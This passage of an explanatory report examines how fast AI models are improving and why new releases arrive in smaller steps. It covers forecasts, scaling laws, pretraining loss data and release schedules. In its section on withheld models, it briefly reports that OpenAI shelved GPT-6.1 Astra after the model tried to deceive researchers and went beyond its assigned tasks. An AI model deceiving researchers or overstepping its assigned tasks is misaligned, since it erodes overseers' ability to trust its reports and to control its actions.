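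Models have still improved at work graded by people, quickly on the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's own tasks, and more slowly in the MIT study of ordinary office work. So progress extends to work that a program can't grade, but nobody has shown that it is as fast there as on METR's chart.

### Who expects the pace to last

We can't tell from past data how fast models will improve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results. All four match the past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

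Even short-term forecasts are difficult. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this was much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original prediction, although the new tasks are harder than those Cotra had in mind.

The most aggressive forecasts now come from people who expect AI to speed up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a company will probably be able to do better research in 2027 with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced them most, so their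 forecast would be much less convincing if AI were actually speeding up development by a factor of 1.4 or less.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what it would take to double the pace of model improvement. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If 40% of the improvement comes from compute and 60% from algorithms, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so with no extra experiments, researchers would have to get about 2.7², or seven times, as much done.

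New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates roughly ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff report informally. If better models keep raising that number, progress could compound, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

But people are poor judges of their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial showed. Kwa estimated, based on code from the second quarter of 2026, that a researcher's output at Anthropic had risen only about 2.5-fold. In the simplified calculation above, that would make overall progress about 1.35 times as fast (0.4 + 0.6 × √2.5), close to METR's figure for all developers. Newer models may have raised output further since then.

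The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in November. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence of what AI can do on problems where a computer can check each step of a proof. AI research is partly like that, because a training run ends in a score, but somebody first has to choose which experiments to run with the available computing power.

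Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast on 27 November, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has previously argued that AI research needs large experiments as well as clever researchers, so automated researchers would soon run short of computing power. Cotra's calculation includes the same limit. If the number of experiments stays fixed, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again takes four times as much research work.

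Erdil doesn't expect progress to stop, either. Even the 2040 estimate falls well within the career of someone who qualifies as a lawyer today.

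## Why do new models arrive in smaller steps?

New models arrive in smaller steps mainly because companies release them more often. Since 2024, training methods have let a company improve the same underlying model several times, and competition gives it a reason to release each improvement quickly. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 mostly count against a different cause that many people suspected in 2025, that ever larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

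How fast models improve from here depends partly on why the steps are smaller. If larger training runs brought less and less improvement, yearly progress would slow unless something else made up for it. Customers still get the same improvement over a year if companies are merely dividing it among more releases.

### What ten times the computing buys

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To score its predictions, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, or log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and raising that chance to 47% would reduce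 the loss to 0.76.

A scaling law describes how the loss falls as the computing used for training, *C*, grows:

loss = *L*₀ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*L*₀ is the part that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible error. With an exponent α of 0.05, ten times the computing multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%:

| Computing | Reducible error left | Fall since the row above |
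|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 89 | 11 |
| 100 | 79 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 9 |

Halving the reducible error would take about a million times as much computing (2 to the power of 20). The returns diminish steeply but predictably. *Pretraining Scaling* (2026), a blog post, argues that companies spent billions on large runs because they could forecast the results from small ones.

Under this law, each tenfold increase in computing removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible error, so a company that can keep multiplying its computing can keep improving its models at a steady rate. Smaller increases produce smaller improvements. OpenAI used to give each whole-number generation of GPT about 100 times the computing of the one before, which at this exponent cuts the reducible error by 21%. A threefold increase cuts it by only 5%.

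### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, did about as well on benchmarks as its pretraining computing would predict, or slightly better, according to the essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. The model used ten times as much pretraining computing as GPT-4 and is usually cited as evidence that gains from pretraining are shrinking. The essay estimates how much benchmark scores should rise with computing by comparing eight Llama 3 models. These vary greatly in size, but Meta released them within eight months of each other, so their training methods differ little.

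GPT-4.5 disappointed people even though the scaling law held, partly because of its price. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Another reason was that it may have been worse at coding than a smaller rival, Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought it was worse.

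OpenAI had also found a cheaper way to improve its models. The figures below come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, as reproduced in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so they aren't comparable with the public ECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
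|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score ten points above GPT-4o's, while o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 also came out after o1, so customers compared an expensive new model with a reasoning model that already scored higher.

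OpenAI has not published how much computing GPT-5 used. If it had followed the old pattern, pretraining would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the final training run very likely used less than GPT-4.5's. In its rough example of why, a company that spends $200 million on pretraining could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new reasoning training.

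OpenAI could in principle have applied the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes this would have taken too many experiments and too much time, while Anthropic was winning at coding.

The research firm SemiAnalysis goes further and thinks o1, o3 and GPT-5 were all built on base models from the GPT-4o era, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*. OpenAI never confirmed this, but the nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit this claim well.

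Diminishing returns therefore partly explain the smaller steps after GPT-4. Larger training runs still helped, but companies could get more for their money elsewhere, so few tried much larger ones. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computing. At an exponent of 0.05, that increase was too small to expect another leap.

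### Pretraining pays again

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki hopes that companies will use such figures to agree on safety limits, but the figures also help settle the argument about pretraining.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. It was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI hasn't released.

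The improvement in loss seems to have mattered in practice. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

The losses of Anthropic's models have fallen too, though the company measures them on different text. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in November. The drop was about 0.020 a year up to Mythos Preview and has been 0.022 a year since, so the pace has hardly changed among released models. But Anthropic also has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.225, and including it roughly doubles the recent rate.

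It is less certain that the gains came from *larger* runs. Raschka reads OpenAI's data as proof that pretraining hasn't reached a plateau, but he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If α were 0.05 on OpenAI's test, getting from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's by adding compute alone would take at least 30 times as much compute. 财经网's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the largest training run in OpenAI's history, with pretraining on more than 100,000 GPUs, but better data and methods probably helped as well.

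At Anthropic, methods seem to matter more than size. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, has said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each training token. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore take 9 × 10^25 operations, just below McCandlish's figure. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single training run, because algorithms are improving so quickly.

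OpenAI's sevenfold figure is uncertain, partly because the test text is a small sample from the company's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress and made the early part of the curve too flat, but it can't easily explain a steep fall two years later.

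The steep fall in loss may also come partly from a backlog of research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), written under a pseudonym, argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of research at once. If so, loss won't keep falling at the recent rate. According to 机器之心, METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI, so a given fall in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability.

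### Many releases from one base model

A large pretraining run takes perhaps three or four months, by the outside estimates that gw cites, and a company that wants a better base model usually has to start another run. But reinforcement learning can continue from an existing model. The company builds a new set of tasks, such as bugs to fix or spreadsheets to complete, trains the model on them and releases the result. It can repeat this with more tasks a few months later.

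Anthropic, for example, released Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025. All three had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5, so customers got two upgrades without any improvement in pretraining.

These gains took little extra computing at first. Until about September 2024, companies typically used 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI. If pretraining uses 100 units of computing and reinforcement learning uses 1, tripling the reinforcement learning raises the total by 2%, from 101 to 103. If reinforcement learning also uses 100 units, tripling it doubles the total, from 200 to 400.

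The best-known argument for a coming slowdown rests on that arithmetic. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, companies could increase this later training tenfold every four months, from 1 unit to 100 in eight months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the company's total computing. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought the faster growth probably couldn't last much more than a year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that reinforcement learning would then have given progress a one-time boost, moving the long-term trend in time horizons forward by less than a year.

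The argument has not held up so far in 2026. The gains from reinforcement learning were supposed to have faded by now, but the yearly pace of progress has not slowed. The forecast could still be right about reinforcement learning itself. Companies don't publish how much of their computing goes to it, and pretraining started improving faster at about the time those gains were supposed to fade, so better pretraining may have made up for the loss.

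*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers another reason the slowdown might be late. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later, which would have kept the frontier advancing after OpenAI's early gains. If so, there is less reason to expect another speedup, but it doesn't follow that either company is about to slow down.

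### Releasing before a rival does

The time between releases has fallen at both OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Company | Models | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 14 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 | February to August 2025 | 80 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | December 2025 to April 2026 | 44 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 4 months |
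| Anthropic | Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | June to November 2026 | 77 days |

These averages depend on which models count. The table leaves out most variants, and including GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 upgrade, would halve the first gap to seven months. The fall would still be large, but it hasn't been steady. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 133 days after GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.6 Sol in between.

Companies now also release models in families. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol and Luna within the same month. If all three count as new models, the average step is small, because the cheaper models aren't meant to beat the flagship.

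A company that fears being overtaken releases sooner because waiting can lose it customers. Suppose two companies start level and each improves its models by one point a month. One releases every month, while the other waits six months for a big launch. Just before that launch, its public model is five points behind, even though its researchers have made the same progress. Developers can often switch models in an afternoon, so many of them will have left by then. The launch would look impressive, but it would only bring the company level again.

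In 2023, OpenAI could wait to release a new model because no rival had one as good as GPT-4. Now that a lead typically lasts a few weeks, it has to release models more often. This explanation fits the release dates well, although no company has published its reasons for choosing them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that more frequent releases explain the disappointment with GPT-5 better than a slowdown does.

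Safety rules could make the steps larger again. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and that Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period before companies use a new model in their own research. If every company waited longer, progress per year would slow, but each release could bring a bigger improvement. People who judge progress by how much each release improves might then think it had sped up.

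### Models the public doesn't get

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Gangwar writes that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. It was due in October and was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Because of the decision, customers went straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, in one step instead of the two OpenAI had planned.

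Anthropic restricts models differently. It offers Fable to everyone, but limits Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, to authorised organisations. A test of Fable can therefore understate what the underlying model can do in cybersecurity or biology. On other work, the two should be about equally good.

Mythos Preview had no public version, so customers had to wait for Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) describes a "striking leap" in Mythos Preview's benchmark scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the model scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken around six months.

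At least in cybersecurity, a public model made a similar leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' observation that OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. So a model held back from the public isn't necessarily far ahead of the ones people can already use.

Anthropic's capability scores for its released and internal models show how far behind the public versions can be:

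| Month (2026) | Best released model | Best internal model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 186.3 | 6.9 |

In September, Anthropic had a stronger model than the one it released in November. Its best internal model improved by 4.5 points between those months, while its best public model improved by two. But two months of data are far too little to show that the gap between internal and public models is growing. If the gap stayed the same, public models would be weaker than the best internal ones but would improve at the same rate.

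Fable 5.2's unusually large step in November may be partly due to which tests Epoch AI includes in the ECI. The model set a public ECI record by five points, but it beats Opus 5.5 by only two points on Anthropic's own index, which may combine different tests.

### Releases that mainly cut the price

A company can use a better training method to make its best model more capable, or to offer the same ability at a lower price. In the second case, the new model may be hardly more capable than the best existing ones, although many customers will benefit from the lower price.

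Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, considerably less than Fable 5.1, and customers can run it 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Mowshowitz considers Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.2 for editing, but he also points to a large gain on the Remote Labor Index as evidence that Fable 5.2 can do work that was impossible before. The lower price is probably the main improvement for people who never needed that work done.

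Suppose a lawyer gives a model 200,000 tokens of contracts and gets back 50,000 tokens of analysis. At GPT-4.5's launch price, that would have cost $22.50. Fable 5.2 is a far better model and costs $3.60 for the same number of tokens, although it may use more tokens to reason. This continues an earlier trend. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

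OpenAI had similar aims for its November release. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. An employer who found GPT-6 Astra too expensive in September for checking thousands of invoices might be able to afford the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November.

### Which causes have the best evidence

Some of these causes are much better established than others as explanations for smaller steps. From strongest to weakest, they are:

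1. More frequent releases. The dates are public, and dividing the same progress among more models must make the average step smaller. Competition is very probably the main motive, but that part is an inference. This cause implies finer steps, not slower progress.
2. Reinforcement learning on existing base models. Anthropic's three Sonnet models are close to a direct demonstration, because their scores rose while their pretraining loss stayed the same. Progress per year has been faster since companies adopted this kind of training, and the predicted slowdown hasn't appeared.
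3. Releases that mainly cut costs. These clearly exist, but nobody seems to have worked out how much of the fall in the average step they account for. They don't imply slower progress either, unless companies start to put most of their research into lower prices.
4. Diminishing returns to pretraining. This is the one cause here that would imply slower progress. The returns do diminish, and they help explain why no model repeated GPT-4's leap in 2024 or 2025. They are a poor explanation for the steps of 2026, when pretraining improved faster than before at OpenAI.
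5. Models held back or restricted. The cases are well documented, but they mostly delay a step or merge two into one. That can make the public steps larger, so they explain very little of why the steps are small.
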